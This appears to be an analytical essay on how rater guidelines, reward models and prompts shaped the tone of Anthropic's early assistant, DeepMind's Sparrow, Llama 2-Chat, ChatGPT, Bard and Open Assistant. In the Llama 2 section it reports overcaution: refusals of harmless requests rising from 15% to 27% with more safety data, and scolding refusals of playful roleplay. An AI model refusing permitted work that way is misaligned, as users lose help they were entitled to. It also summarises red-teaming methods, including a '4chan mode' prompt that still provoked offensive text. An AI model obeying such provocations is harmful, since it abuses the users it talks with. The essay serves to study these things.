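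Late in the project, Anthropic let one group of raters, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, edit one of the model's answers. It recorded the edited version as better than the original. Edits accounted for less than 10% of the last batch of comparisons.

### Choosing the more harmful answer

For the harmlessness data, Anthropic told raters to get the AI to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the task in detail. Raters chose their own topics, kept to one per attack and avoided obvious profanity. After each message they picked the more harmful of two answers, and the conversation continued from there. Conversations usually lasted up to four turns. Anthropic deliberately didn't define "harmful". It then trained the reward model to give a lower score to the answer that raters had picked.

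A rater might call the assistant useless and get two replies, one that returns the insult and one that apologises and tries again. The rater is looking for obnoxious behaviour and picks the insult. The reward model learns to score the apology higher, and reinforcement learning makes calm replies to abuse more common. No one has asked for an even temper, as the rater has only identified a loss of temper as bad behaviour, partly because of the word "obnoxious".

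The reversed choices penalise only the volatile side of neuroticism. An assistant that answered abuse with anxious self-reproach wouldn't be obnoxious or offensive, so a rater would have no clear reason to pick that reply as the more harmful one. The choices provide even less information about warmth. If both replies are civil refusals, one icy and one gentle, neither is harmful and the rater's choice is close to arbitrary. The rule about refusing politely was on the advanced page, which Anthropic linked only from the helpfulness task.

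People often tried to make the assistant offensive. When reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 conversations by topic, "hate speech and offensive language" and "bullying and harassment" were among the five most frequent labels. But Ganguli and colleagues report that attempts to elicit offensive language seemed less successful than requests for advice on violence. If so, relatively few comparisons contained a reply in which the model was nasty.

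In these conversations, models with the 14-conversation prompt were no harder to provoke than models with a single example conversation, although the prompt had reduced toxicity in automatic tests. RLHF models trained on the raters' comparisons were harder to provoke, and increasingly so at larger sizes. This suggests that the prompt made models polite in ordinary conversation, but that the harmlessness comparisons did more to improve their behaviour under attack. However, the measure covers every kind of harm, so an assistant could score better by refusing to help with crimes without becoming any more composed. An RLHF model still produced offensive text when Anthropic's own staff asked it to enter "4chan mode", named after an online forum known for abuse.

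Bai and colleagues thought that because raters always picked the worse reply, the model could learn from the data what to avoid, but not what a sophisticated answer to a hostile message looks like. The trained assistant often stonewalled. In one example from the paper, it was asked why liberals are so stupid and replied that it was sorry and didn't understand the question. The reply is courteous and calm but unhelpful. Bai and colleagues wanted future raters to choose the best reply instead, so that models could learn something closer to "hostage negotiation".

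For *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Anthropic trained its initial assistants only on people's helpfulness comparisons. For harmlessness, it used AI feedback instead of human labels, except in the models it used for comparison. People's judgements therefore still shaped the assistant through the helpfulness task, for which Anthropic had asked for friendliness.

### About twenty prolific raters

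Anthropic first invited American workers with a "Masters" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It identified the most prolific, about 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and reviewed how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Those who did well became "select" workers. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of answers, and they found it easier to check workers' writing than their choices between answers. Anthropic vetted workers from Upwork with similarly light checks. By the end it had about 30 select workers, roughly half from each site, and it gave other Mechanical Turk workers mainly red-team tasks.

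Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not screen raters for agreement with its researchers. When it later compared the two groups' choices on about 320 pairs, they agreed about 63% of the time, give or take about five points. Guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor compared with similar projects, though they suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

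The low agreement between raters and researchers makes it less likely that raters just reproduced Anthropic's taste, but it doesn't show whether they differed on tone or on content. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. A likely reason is that training on many people's choices averages out individual quirks and keeps shared preferences, which would include a liking for friendly answers if most raters had one.

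The raters may have shared ideas about manners. In an anonymous survey of 28 select workers and 115 others, 68% of the select workers were white, 71% had at least a college degree and 82% were between 25 and 44. Of the others, 82% were white and 64% had a degree. OpenAI's raters were more international, so the two companies' data probably reflect different conventions of courtesy. About 20 people did most of the work, so the raters were also less varied than Bai and colleagues' appeal to the "wisdom of the crowd" suggests.

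Anthropic collected the comparisons in three batches.

| Batch | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Distilled model, filtered by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

For the second batch, the distilled model usually wrote 16 answers to each message, and a reward model trained on the first batch selected the ones that raters saw. Raters' early preferences therefore affected which answers they could choose between later. If one in ten of the distilled model's answers were notably warm, both answers would be warm in 1% of first-batch pairs. If the reward model then always ranked warm answers highest and passed on the best two of 16, both would be warm about 49% of the time, which is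 the chance that at least two of the 16 are warm. A real reward model's scores depend on many other qualities, so the true shift would have been much smaller, though in the same direction. In the third batch, raters were choosing between answers from models already trained on earlier choices.

### How the trained assistant sounded

Bai and colleagues didn't measure politeness, warmth or composure directly, but their comparisons are public, and later researchers have searched them for the traits that raters rewarded. They also published many of the assistant's answers. To avoid cherry-picking, they generated 17 answers to each prompt and printed the one that their final reward model ranked in the middle.

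The assistant's answers are often warm. It recommends a therapist, sleep and supportive friends to a user who feels depressed, and ends by saying it truly cares about the user. At least four answers to one set of questions close with "Hope that helps!", which appears in none of the 14 conversations in the prompt. Bai and colleagues also had their models complete sentences about people of different races and religions, and an automatic sentiment classifier rated the results as more positive towards every group after RLHF. They had some doubts about the classifier, which gave a low score to a respectful description of an atheist.

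Anthropic had requested empathy towards a depressed user, and the prompt had shown it. The sign-off is harder to trace. Raters may have liked it, but before training its reward models on raters' choices, Anthropic had pretrained them on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, including which answers readers had voted up. People on such forums often end replies that way, so the habit could have come from there rather than from Anthropic's instructions or its raters' taste.

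One printed answer plainly breaks the instructions. When a user asks whether their feet are too big, the assistant responds kindly, recommends shoes with good arch support and adds that it personally loves comfy flats and sneakers, which make it feel comfortable and confident. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the assistant has a body. A rater who had read the advanced page should have marked this answer down for the same reason as the one about Cody, but the final reward model placed it in the middle of the 17.

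## Sparrow, late 2022: rules against insults and claimed emotions

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (September 2022) described Sparrow, a chatbot made by DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. An assistant that claimed to love comfy flats would have broken at least two of the rules DeepMind wrote for Sparrow. The chatbot answered questions and could look up evidence through Google before it replied. It was a research model, and Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said it was not ready to be deployed, according to VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*.

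DeepMind asked raters to choose the answer they preferred in one task and to judge whether an answer broke a written rule in another. It trained a separate reward model on each kind of judgement, so the two scores should mostly separate the manner raters liked from the manner DeepMind required.

### Picking the best answer

In the preference task, a rater read an unfinished conversation and chose the best next statement from two to five candidates, most often four. According to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), the question was which answer participants "like the most". On a sample screen in the paper, raters choose the AI's best next statement and can mark all the candidates as high or low quality. The screen doesn't define "best" or mention tone, but DeepMind shortened the instructions in the sample, so raters may have seen more guidance.

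Other parts of the task directed raters towards facts. Before choosing, they answered questions such as whether the AI should search the internet and whether each candidate reply was plausible and supported by the quoted evidence. Raters who have just checked two replies for accuracy will probably choose the correct one, even if the other is more pleasant.

Raters also did 5 to 10 practice tasks written by the researchers. After each one, they saw the correct answer and an explanation of the expert's choice. The paper doesn't reproduce these explanations, so it's unclear whether any of them included instructions on manner. DeepMind later used data only from raters who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks.

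The raters made about 49,900 comparisons, and DeepMind added 23,412 from GopherCite, an earlier model that supported its answers with quotations. Some of the comparisons were between possible user messages rather than Sparrow's replies, since DeepMind also had models write the user's side of conversations. The preference model extends the two-answer formula from the first section to any number of candidates. If candidate $i$ has score $r_i$, the probability that raters choose candidate $b$ is

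$$P(b) = \frac{\exp(r_b)}{\sum_i \exp(r_i)}.$$

In training, DeepMind paired each chosen answer with a rejected one and added a distractor, an answer taken from an unrelated conversation. The model therefore learned to score a charming reply to a different question below a blunt reply to the right one. If a rater marked every candidate as bad, DeepMind used an imaginary answer as the winner, with a score of 0, the expected average.

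### Trying to break a rule

In the other task, adversarial probing, DeepMind gave each rater one rule and asked them to steer the conversation so that the model would break it. The rater then judged whether the model had broken the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations. It discarded the "unsure" ratings and grouped the rest into two categories, broken and followed.

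DeepMind's raters knew which offence to look for, whereas Anthropic's red-team raters had decided for themselves what counted as harmful. The DeepMind raters' own taste could still affect whether they judged an answer brusque or insulting, but they did not have to decide whether insults were bad.

The rule model takes the conversation and the text of one of DeepMind's rules as input and estimates whether Sparrow followed that rule. OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidelines affected their reward models only through raters' choices, although OpenAI later also scored answers against written statements, in a method it called rule-based rewards.

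Some raters were unpleasant to the model and regretted it. One wrote, "I do feel bad for some of the negative things I said." DeepMind then revised the instructions to say it understood that the conversations might not reflect raters' beliefs.

### What the 23 rules cover

The table groups the rules by how they relate to manner. The last column gives the share of ratings in which raters judged that the model had broken the rule. The conversations came from many models used during the project, so these figures don't describe the finished Sparrow.

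| Subject | Rules | Ratings | Judged broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | No threats, sexual aggression, identity attacks, insults, or hate and harassment | 2,449 | 9–15% |
| Bias against groups | No stereotypes or microaggressions | 1,061 | 10–14% |
| Warmth and emotional display | No relationship with the user; no claimed preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs | 6,857 | 28–41% |
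| Other claims to be human | No body; no human identity or life history | 5,047 | 30–33% |
| Facts and advice | Be plausible; no assumptions about the user, claimed real-world actions, conspiracy theories, or medical, legal or financial advice | 7,564 | 8–27% |
| Harm in general | No statements that could be considered harmful | 955 | 22% |
| Quality of conversation | Make sense, stay on topic, be receptive, don't repeat | 3,589 | 23–26% |

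None of the 23 rules requires politeness or warmth. Despite its name, the "be receptive" rule only requires Sparrow to address the user's queries clearly. In the train example, "17:15." and "You'll arrive at 17:15. Have a lovely trip!" both comply with every rule, so the choice between them depends on the preference score.

DeepMind's rule against insults sets a minimum standard of courtesy that prohibits contemptuous answers but not cold ones. It explicitly covers the conversation partner as well as other people, which OpenAI had left unclear when it asked for kindness to "other humans".

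Sparrow's rules on warmth set an upper limit. One of them, "Do not build a relationship to the user", fits poorly with the comparison to a friend that Anthropic had offered its raters. DeepMind based its rules against human-like claims on a review by Weidinger and colleagues (2021), who warned that people may rely too much on a system they take for a person, or use it unsafely. These rules, including the two on body and identity, account for 43% of all the ratings, nearly five times as many as the rules on hostility.

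Many ordinary courtesies involve claiming a feeling. "I'm so happy for you" and "I'd love to help" break the rule on emotions if a rater reads them literally, while "Congratulations!" does not. The Anthropic assistant that told a depressed user it truly cared would have broken the rule too. Sparrow could still be warm by taking an interest in the user, as long as it didn't mention its own feelings. Raters found the emotions rule the easiest to break, at 41%, perhaps because language models learn from text by people, who often mention their feelings.

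Together, the rules come close to specifying composure. An assistant breaks one rule if it returns an insult and another if it says it feels hurt or anxious. The rules therefore cover both sides of neuroticism, volatility and withdrawal, whereas Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons penalised only volatility. DeepMind probably wasn't aiming for an even temper, since it justified the emotions rule by the danger of overreliance. That rule also bans claims of happiness, so a model that follows the rules is calm partly because it claims no feelings at all.

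### Politeness in the prompt

DeepMind did ask for politeness in writing, but in the model's prompt, which opens by describing Sparrow as "built to be respectful, polite and inclusive". The phrase comes from a prompt for Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind language model, in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). DeepMind built Sparrow from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter successor to Gopher, and reused the wording with the new assistant's name.

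Rae and colleagues followed the description with a sample conversation, which is more playful than the three adjectives suggest. After naming the current US president, the assistant adds that the user probably knew that already. Asked which of two presidents is better, it replies that it doesn't like politics very much. The reply pleasantly avoids an argument, but it claims a dislike, which the later rule on preferences and feelings forbids. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind chose at random among its own prompts, the original Gopher prompt and no prompt at all, so in part of the training the example contradicted the rule.

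The Gopher experiments contain some evidence that the prompt affected manners. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to continue a toxic text in a toxic way without the prompt, but when it was included, toxicity did not rise with size across models ranging from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. Rae and colleagues suggested that larger models follow the prompt better, including its request for respect and politeness. But the prompt also set up a conversation with a knowledgeable assistant, and that role alone could have produced cleaner language.

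DeepMind also wrote a less safe version of the prompt for Sparrow, without the sentence about respect and politeness. This version left out other material too, so any difference in manner between the answers could be due to those other changes. A clean test would delete only the one sentence and have raters judge the courtesy of the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. DeepMind didn't report such a test.

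In a mock-up that DeepMind published, Sparrow answers a user's greeting by introducing itself and saying it was "trained to be respectful, polite and inclusive". This description matches the wording of the prompt, but none of the rules mention respect or politeness, so it is poor evidence of what raters rewarded.

### Adding raters' taste to the rules

For reinforcement learning, DeepMind had to combine two scores on different scales. It normalised each one by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, then added them. With $N(\cdot)$ for that normalisation, the reward for an answer of $T$ tokens was

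$$R = N(R_{\text{preference}}) + N\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule } i}\right) - \text{penalties},$$

where $n$ is the number of rules. The penalties were a small charge per token, to keep answers short, and a large one for bad formatting. DeepMind used two preference models for the assistant's answers, one trained on all the comparisons and the other only on answers without evidence.

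After normalisation, preferences and rules have about the same influence on the reward. An answer one standard deviation above average in raters' liking and one below average on the rules gets an average reward. "I'm so happy for you!" could raise the preference score but lower the rule score, while "Congratulations!" could raise the first without lowering the second. If raters liked warmth, training should have favoured warmth that makes no claim about the assistant. The per-token penalty slightly discouraged any pleasantry.

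Averaging over the rules also dilutes each one. Suppose all 23 rules are included and an insult lowers the estimated chance of compliance with the insult rule from 95% to 15%, leaving the others unchanged. The average then falls by $0.80/23$, or about 0.035. If the averages have a standard deviation of 0.05, that is a drop of 0.7 standard deviations, which an insulting answer could offset by being 0.7 standard deviations more popular. In practice, an insult would probably also count against the rules on harassment and general harm, and few raters would prefer an insulting answer.

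DeepMind set the penalty coefficient β at 0.2, as in the first section's illustration, so the 88% politeness calculated there also applies here if raw preference scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is 2, normalisation halves the gap between the answers and politeness falls to 73%. Training probably did not reach either figure, partly because DeepMind froze 64 of the model's 80 layers to save memory.

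When in use, Sparrow also wrote several answers, and the reward models were used to pick the one to show. Raters' preferences and DeepMind's rules could therefore affect its manner again after training.

### Fewer broken rules, but not fewer insults

Raters who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with the original prompted model. The 8% covers every kind of rule, including the one against financial advice, so it doesn't measure manners alone.

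Sparrow improved on most rules, but not on those against insults, stereotypes, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. The researchers attributed the lack of improvement on insults mainly to a shortage of data. They had 562 ratings for that rule, compared with 4,302 for the rule on feelings and opinions. They also noted that the rule model was trained on conversations without search results, while the preference model tended to favour answers that quoted evidence. This could explain why Sparrow kept giving medical advice, since it could find persuasive sources, but it is less clear how it would lead to insults.

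The shortage was partly deliberate. To protect raters, DeepMind strictly limited how many harmful examples it collected and how often each rater saw them, which left less data for training the model not to be abusive. It raised the limits only if raters reported no harm to their well-being, and few reported any. In 2.3% of the 533 surveys completed after probing, raters reported a worse effect than from similar tasks without harmful language, as did 6.2% of the 209 raters who judged finished conversations.

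There may also have been little room for improvement. Raters judged the insult rule broken in 14% of ratings, about a third of the rate for the emotions rule, and the starting model's prompt already described it as polite. If the prompt had removed most insults, a rule model trained on a few hundred examples could have added little. DeepMind would have needed many more attempts per rule to tell a small gain from none.

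The documented request in the prompt explains Sparrow's politeness better than the rules do. Raters' taste could also have made Sparrow more polite through the preference score, but DeepMind didn't measure courtesy separately. The answers DeepMind printed to show Sparrow using evidence are mostly plain. Asked for the capital of Prussia, Sparrow answers Berlin and explains that Prussia is now part of Germany, with no greeting or offer of further help. DeepMind chose these examples for their accuracy, so they are weak evidence of how Sparrow would talk to someone who was upset.

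### How far the raters agreed

When raters chose the best of three answers, they agreed 67% of the time, excluding ties. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed 73% of the time, but they chose between only two answers, so more of their agreement could be chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. DeepMind reports an alpha of 0.44. OpenAI's raters agreed 72.6% of the time, which is roughly equivalent to an alpha of $1 - 0.274/0.5$, or about 0.45, if the two options are equally likely. DeepMind's raters were therefore about as consistent as OpenAI's, though both groups disagreed often.

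When new raters judged the probing conversations again, they agreed little on some of the subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions. DeepMind suggested that better instructions or training for raters might help.

DeepMind recruited its raters through an online crowdsourcing platform and accepted only native English speakers in the United Kingdom with at least an undergraduate degree. About a third had a postgraduate degree, 81% were white and 61% were aged 25 to 44. If educated British people share a taste for understatement, the preference model would have learned it. DeepMind acknowledged that it had studied only an English-speaking assistant and that other languages and cultures would need further work.

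## Public chatbots of 2023: Llama 2, ChatGPT, Bard and Open Assistant

DeepMind did not release Sparrow to the public, but Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023 for anyone to download, for research or commercial use. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's training at length and summarises the rater guidelines in an appendix. The summary does not mention friendliness, warmth or staying calm. Meta instead specified the manner it wanted in prompts for the model.

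### What Llama 2's raters wrote

Meta's raters first wrote demonstrations, making up both the user's message and the answer. Meta asked for answers that were informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless. When a message could lead to a problematic answer, Meta told them to put harmlessness before informativeness and helpfulness. OpenAI had put helpfulness first when training InstructGPT and had used an order similar to Meta's only when evaluating it.

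None of the five qualities concerns manner. In the train example, "17:15." and "You'll arrive at 17:15. Have a lovely trip!" both have all five. Meta also listed kinds of answer to avoid, such as those that promote crime, dangerous behaviour or sexually explicit content. The list bars offensive and abusive behaviour "towards the user or other people", but not coldness.

One of the printed demonstrations shows how strictly a rater could apply this. The rater, writing as the user, asks for a brutal roast with swearing. The answer is a refusal, on the grounds that intentionally hurting someone's feelings is never acceptable, with a suggestion to give constructive feedback instead. Under the order of priorities that OpenAI used in training, raters should have preferred a funny roast. Meta chose this exchange to illustrate its safety data, so it presumably approved of putting courtesy above a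 user's explicit wish to be insulted.

A team of content managers reviewed the demonstrations before Meta used them. They checked that each answer fitted the conversation, followed the user's instructions, had no writing errors and avoided the listed harms. They could also edit an answer's structure and style, so the data reflected their taste as well as the raters'. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations because the model's own answers were often as good as the handwritten ones.

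### The template for risky requests

Meta had raters write messages on three groups of risky subjects: crime, hateful or harmful activities, and advice that requires professional qualifications, such as medical advice. A good answer first dealt with any immediate danger, then explained the risks, and then gave more information if possible. For example, if a user asked how to go a week without eating, the rater would first address the user's safety, then explain what fasting can do to the body and perhaps suggest a safer diet.

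This template governs content, but its order could affect how an answer feels, since a distressed user may see concern in an answer that opens with their safety. Meta also wrote longer templates for the model itself, matched to the category of risk. In the one for explicit content, Meta asked for warmth only toward victims of violence or abuse, telling the model to offer them support resources "in an empathetic tone."

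The template for criminal content ends by encouraging the user to ask for more information. This may explain why the finished assistant often ends a refusal by offering further help. After refusing to write a scam email, for instance, it asks whether there is something else it can help with. Unlike Anthropic's "Hope that helps!", this sign-off has an obvious written source. But another printed refusal ends the same way even though Meta prompted the model without a template, so raters may also have liked the offer.

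### Choosing between two answers

For the preference comparisons, raters wrote a message and chose between two answers from different versions of the model. They had to choose even when unsure, and rated the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 8.5 times as many as Anthropic had published. The answers averaged 234 tokens, compared with 88 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, which left more room for pleasantries and lectures.

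Meta ran separate tasks for helpfulness and safety. It defined helpfulness as how well an answer fulfils the request and provides the information requested, and safety as whether the answer is unsafe under its guidelines. Neither definition covers manner. A rater with two equally helpful answers, one friendly and one curt, therefore had to choose by personal taste, unless the unpublished parts of the guidelines covered it.

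In the safety task, Meta's raters picked the safest answer, whereas Anthropic's red-team raters had picked the most harmful. Meta's reward model could therefore learn what a good reply to a hostile message looks like, which Anthropic's researchers had wanted from future data. But in 47% of Meta's safety comparisons, both answers were safe. If one was kind and the other preachy, a rater judging safety had no stated reason to prefer the kind one and may have chosen the one with more warnings.

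Meta also made the reward model take account of how strongly raters felt. If the chosen answer has score $r_c$ and the rejected one $r_r$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where the margin $m$ is larger when the rater saw a bigger difference. With $m = 0$, this is the ordinary way to fit the Bradley-Terry formula. A positive margin pushes scores further apart. If raters choose the politer answer 60% of the time and every pair has a margin of 1, the reward gap settles at about 0.73 instead of 0.405.

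Raters probably gave small margins to pairs that differed only in tone, since few would call a friendly answer significantly better than an equally accurate curt one. The helpfulness reward model also had trouble learning small differences. It agreed with raters on 81% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but on only 55% of pairs with a negligible difference, where guessing gives 50%. Noise or individual taste therefore mostly decided the close pairs.

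A shared taste could still have had a large effect, because Meta's coefficient β was even lower than OpenAI's 0.02, at 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Meta rescaled its scores first, though, so the values aren't strictly comparable. Touvron and colleagues also sampled 25 answers to each of 10 factual and 10 creative prompts, and found that successive rounds of RLHF reduced variety more in the factual answers than in the creative ones. The formula would predict this if raters consistently favoured one way of answering factual questions, but they didn't report which features of the answers had converged.

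Meta used an answer's helpfulness score unless it had tagged the prompt as risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, in which case it used the safety score instead. DeepMind had added its two scores together for Sparrow. Under Meta's method, a high helpfulness score could not make up for an insult that the safety model detected. The threshold caught 55% of the unsafe answers in Meta's test set.

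Other companies' raters also influenced Llama 2-Chat, because Meta added public comparison data to its own. Meta trained the safety reward model partly on Anthropic's harmlessness data, and the helpfulness reward model partly on a sample of public datasets that probably included Anthropic's helpfulness data. Anthropic had asked its raters for an assistant that was "polite and friendly", so some of Llama 2-Chat's warmth may come from Anthropic's instructions.

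### Four tests for raters

Candidates had to pass four tests before they could work on the data.

| Test | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
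| 3 | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| 4 | Written answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | Average above 4 |

In the third test, members of Meta's team answered the questions first, and candidates had to match their preferences on at least 27 of 31, or 87%. Like OpenAI's screening, which had a soft cutoff of 75%, the test probably favoured people who shared the staff's taste in tone. The pass marks aren't directly comparable, though, because a high mark is easy to reach if the questions have obvious answers.

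Meta noticed that data from different vendors and annotation platforms led to markedly different model performance, which confirms that the choice of raters matters, though not that it matters for tone. On some factual questions in a later evaluation against ChatGPT, both models were right and raters preferred Llama 2-Chat's answer for its style. Touvron and colleagues don't describe the style, but the observation fits the view that raters choose by manner when answers are otherwise close.

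### Respectful, friendly and empathetic prompts

Meta asked for a particular manner most directly in Llama 2's system prompt, a text placed before the conversation to steer the model. In the prompt used for its human evaluations, Meta described a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and asked for answers that are "positive in nature". "Respectful" calls for politeness, while "positive" could mean cheerful or just not hostile. The prompt doesn't mention friendliness, empathy or patience. Meta also trained the model to keep following such an instruction for more than 20 turns, so any effect on manner could last through a long conversation.

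In its evaluations, Meta gave ChatGPT and some other rivals the same prompt as Llama 2-Chat. When asked for a haircut that looks great on everybody, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat introduced itself as a helpful and respectful assistant and said it was happy to help. Both adjectives come from the prompt, so the prompt affected how the model presented itself. ChatGPT began by saying that, as an AI language model, it had no personal opinions. The prompt alone therefore doesn't explain the cheerful greeting, and earlier training must have made the difference.

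Meta also put a short description of a safe assistant in front of a risky message, had the model answer, and then trained the model on that answer with the description removed. This is a version of the context distillation that Anthropic had used with its 14 conversations. Meta generated many of the descriptions from templates with adjectives such as "responsible", "respectful" and "wise", which it hoped the model would associate with good behaviour. One published example describes a "friendly and responsible" assistant and another a "knowledgeable and empathetic" one.

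These adjectives make friendliness and empathy specified traits, but Meta applied them only to risky messages and kept an answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. The answers weren't always warm. Given the "empathetic" description, the model refused to write a silly guide claiming that the moon landing was faked, explaining that conspiracy theories can be disrespectful to the people involved.

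In a separate experiment, Meta varied the amount of safety data and compared the model's answers. One prompt asked it to play a woman who thinks pineapple on pizza is an abomination, and invited her out for a slice. With little or no safety data, the model accepted cheerfully and joked about folded pizza. With all the safety data, it declined, called the word "abomination" inappropriate and recommended being respectful and open-minded.

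The helpfulness reward model scored the prim reply 0.04 and the playful ones between 0.81 and 0.92. Raters judging helpfulness therefore seem to have preferred playfulness here, and the scolding came from the safety data. Touvron and colleagues picked this single prompt as an illustration, but they also acknowledge that the assistant could be overly cautious. As Meta added safety data, refusals rose from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

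Llama 2-Chat was at least not hostile. On ToxiGen, an automatic test for toxic text, the share of toxic outputs from the largest model fell from about 25% before fine-tuning to 0.01% after. Demonstrations, comparisons and distilled prompts all discouraged toxic outputs, and Meta did not measure their separate effects on courtesy.

### ChatGPT's reviewers and political questions

OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) less than three months after ChatGPT's launch, in response to complaints about political bias. The post describes the reviewers who shaped the chatbot by rating possible answers to sample inputs. They followed OpenAI's guidelines and met its staff weekly to ask questions. OpenAI outlined only a few categories of input and relied on the model to generalise from the reviewers' ratings.

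With the post, OpenAI published the portion of the guidelines on political and controversial topics, titled *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*. The document is dated July 2022, and according to Fortune (2023), OpenAI updated it that December. In a blog post, Boucher (2023) found the July date odd because ChatGPT came out only in November. OpenAI may have written the first version for an earlier model or while preparing ChatGPT.

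OpenAI told reviewers not to favour any political group. If a user asked for an argument for using more fossil fuels, ChatGPT was to supply it "without qualifiers". If a user asked for an argument for genocide or terrorist attacks, ChatGPT was to describe the arguments of historical people and movements rather than argue "from its own voice".

These lines concern what ChatGPT should say rather than its tone, but two of them still affect its manner. Arguing without qualifiers rules out the lecturing that Llama 2-Chat was prone to, and an assistant that takes no side on a heated subject is less likely to sound angry. Neither requires composure, because a neutral answer can still be brusque to an irritable user.

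OpenAI chose to publish the portion of its guidelines that answered its critics, so the lack of a line on friendliness there is weak evidence about the rest. OpenAI (2024) based parts of its Model Spec, a later public description of intended behaviour, on documents it had already used for RLHF. ChatGPT's reviewers may therefore have had unpublished instructions on manner.

### Google staff rewrite Bard's answers

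Google announced a chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and asked its employees to help correct it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asked each of them for two to four hours, according to Search Engine Land's *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot*. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of Search, then emailed staff a page of dos and don'ts. CNBC saw the email, and other outlets repeated CNBC's reporting.

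9to5Google reported that Google asked employees to test Bard on subjects they knew well and rewrite wrong answers. The reason given was that "Bard learns best by example". The rewritten answers were therefore demonstrations, written by salaried staff rather than by contractors hired for the task.

Google told staff to keep Bard's answers "polite, casual and approachable", write in the first person and maintain an "unopinionated, neutral tone", according to Entrepreneur. Trusted Reviews' *Google checking Bard AI's work with human workers* reported that Google also told them not to imply that Bard had human emotions or experiences.

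As with Sparrow, the ban on claiming feelings limits how a friendly answer can be worded, and writing in the first person makes a slip such as "I'm so glad that worked!" more likely. "You'll arrive at 17:15. Have a lovely trip!" follows all the rules, while "17:15." alone is neutral but hardly approachable. Google in effect asked for warmth, which Sparrow's rules only permitted.

The instruction shows that Google chose this manner, at least for the staff's rewrites. The rewrites' effect on Bard is less clear. Staff correcting an error in their own field probably paid more attention to the facts than to the tone, and Bard may already have been polite before the rewrites.

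### Open Assistant's volunteers

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets for AI, built Open Assistant with volunteers, who wrote both users' messages and assistants' replies, then labelled and ranked the replies. LAION published the volunteers' instructions, its *Guidelines*, and invited them to rate each guideline in a survey and propose changes on GitHub.

LAION's first rule for writing replies is to remain polite and respectful to the user, "even when not given the same courtesy". The second is to talk in a "friendly and approachable manner" unless the user wants something else. LAION thus required composure with rude users, but set no rule against voicing anxiety.

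LAION also encouraged volunteers to vary the degree of politeness when they wrote users' messages, which gave them a way to produce examples of composure. Some volunteers would then be replying to a rude user, and those who followed the first rule would reply civilly. InstructGPT's raters had seldom had the chance to write such replies. The guidelines don't say how rude the users should be, and volunteers could not submit messages that the assistant could only refuse.

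For ranking, LAION put accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost" but also told volunteers to judge replies by how well they followed the guidelines, so friendliness helps decide between equally accurate replies. In the train example, the friendly answer with the right time should come first, the curt one second and the friendly one with the wrong time last. LAION also penalised replies whose superfluous details obscure the answer, but the four words of good wishes in the friendly reply don't obscure the arrival time. None of the other guidelines makes it as clear that the friendly, accurate answer should rank first.

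Volunteers also scored each message from rude to polite, separately from its quality. LAION defined a rude message as one that is dismissive or insulting to the other person, and gave "please" as an example of a polite word. The data has no scale for warmth, though it has one from serious to humorous.

LAION was stricter about opinions than about tone. If asked for its view, the assistant had to present at least two common viewpoints without adopting any of them. If the user insisted, it had to explain that by default it has no personal opinions. The guidelines contain no rule against claiming feelings.

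### The four compared

In the table below, the ChatGPT column covers the lines that OpenAI and the press quoted.

| | Llama 2-Chat | ChatGPT | Bard | Open Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who followed the instructions | Screened raters | Reviewers | Google employees | Volunteers |
| Politeness | No abuse of the user; "respectful" in the system prompt | No line | "Polite" | Polite and respectful |
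| Warmth | "Friendly" and "empathetic" in some prompts for risky messages | No line | "Casual and approachable" | "Friendly and approachable" |
| Composure | No line | No line, but neutral on controversial topics | Neutral tone | Polite even to rude users |
| Claims of emotion or opinion | No line | No position on controversial topics | No human emotion, no opinions | No personal opinions by default |

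Google and LAION wrote down the tone they wanted, and Meta mostly didn't, at least in what it published. This is possibly because Google and LAION worked with large numbers of people they had not selected for taste. Meta tested its raters for agreement with its own staff, so it could expect those who passed to write and choose responses in a style it liked, and may have needed fewer written instructions about tone. This is a guess, since none of the developers explained its choice.

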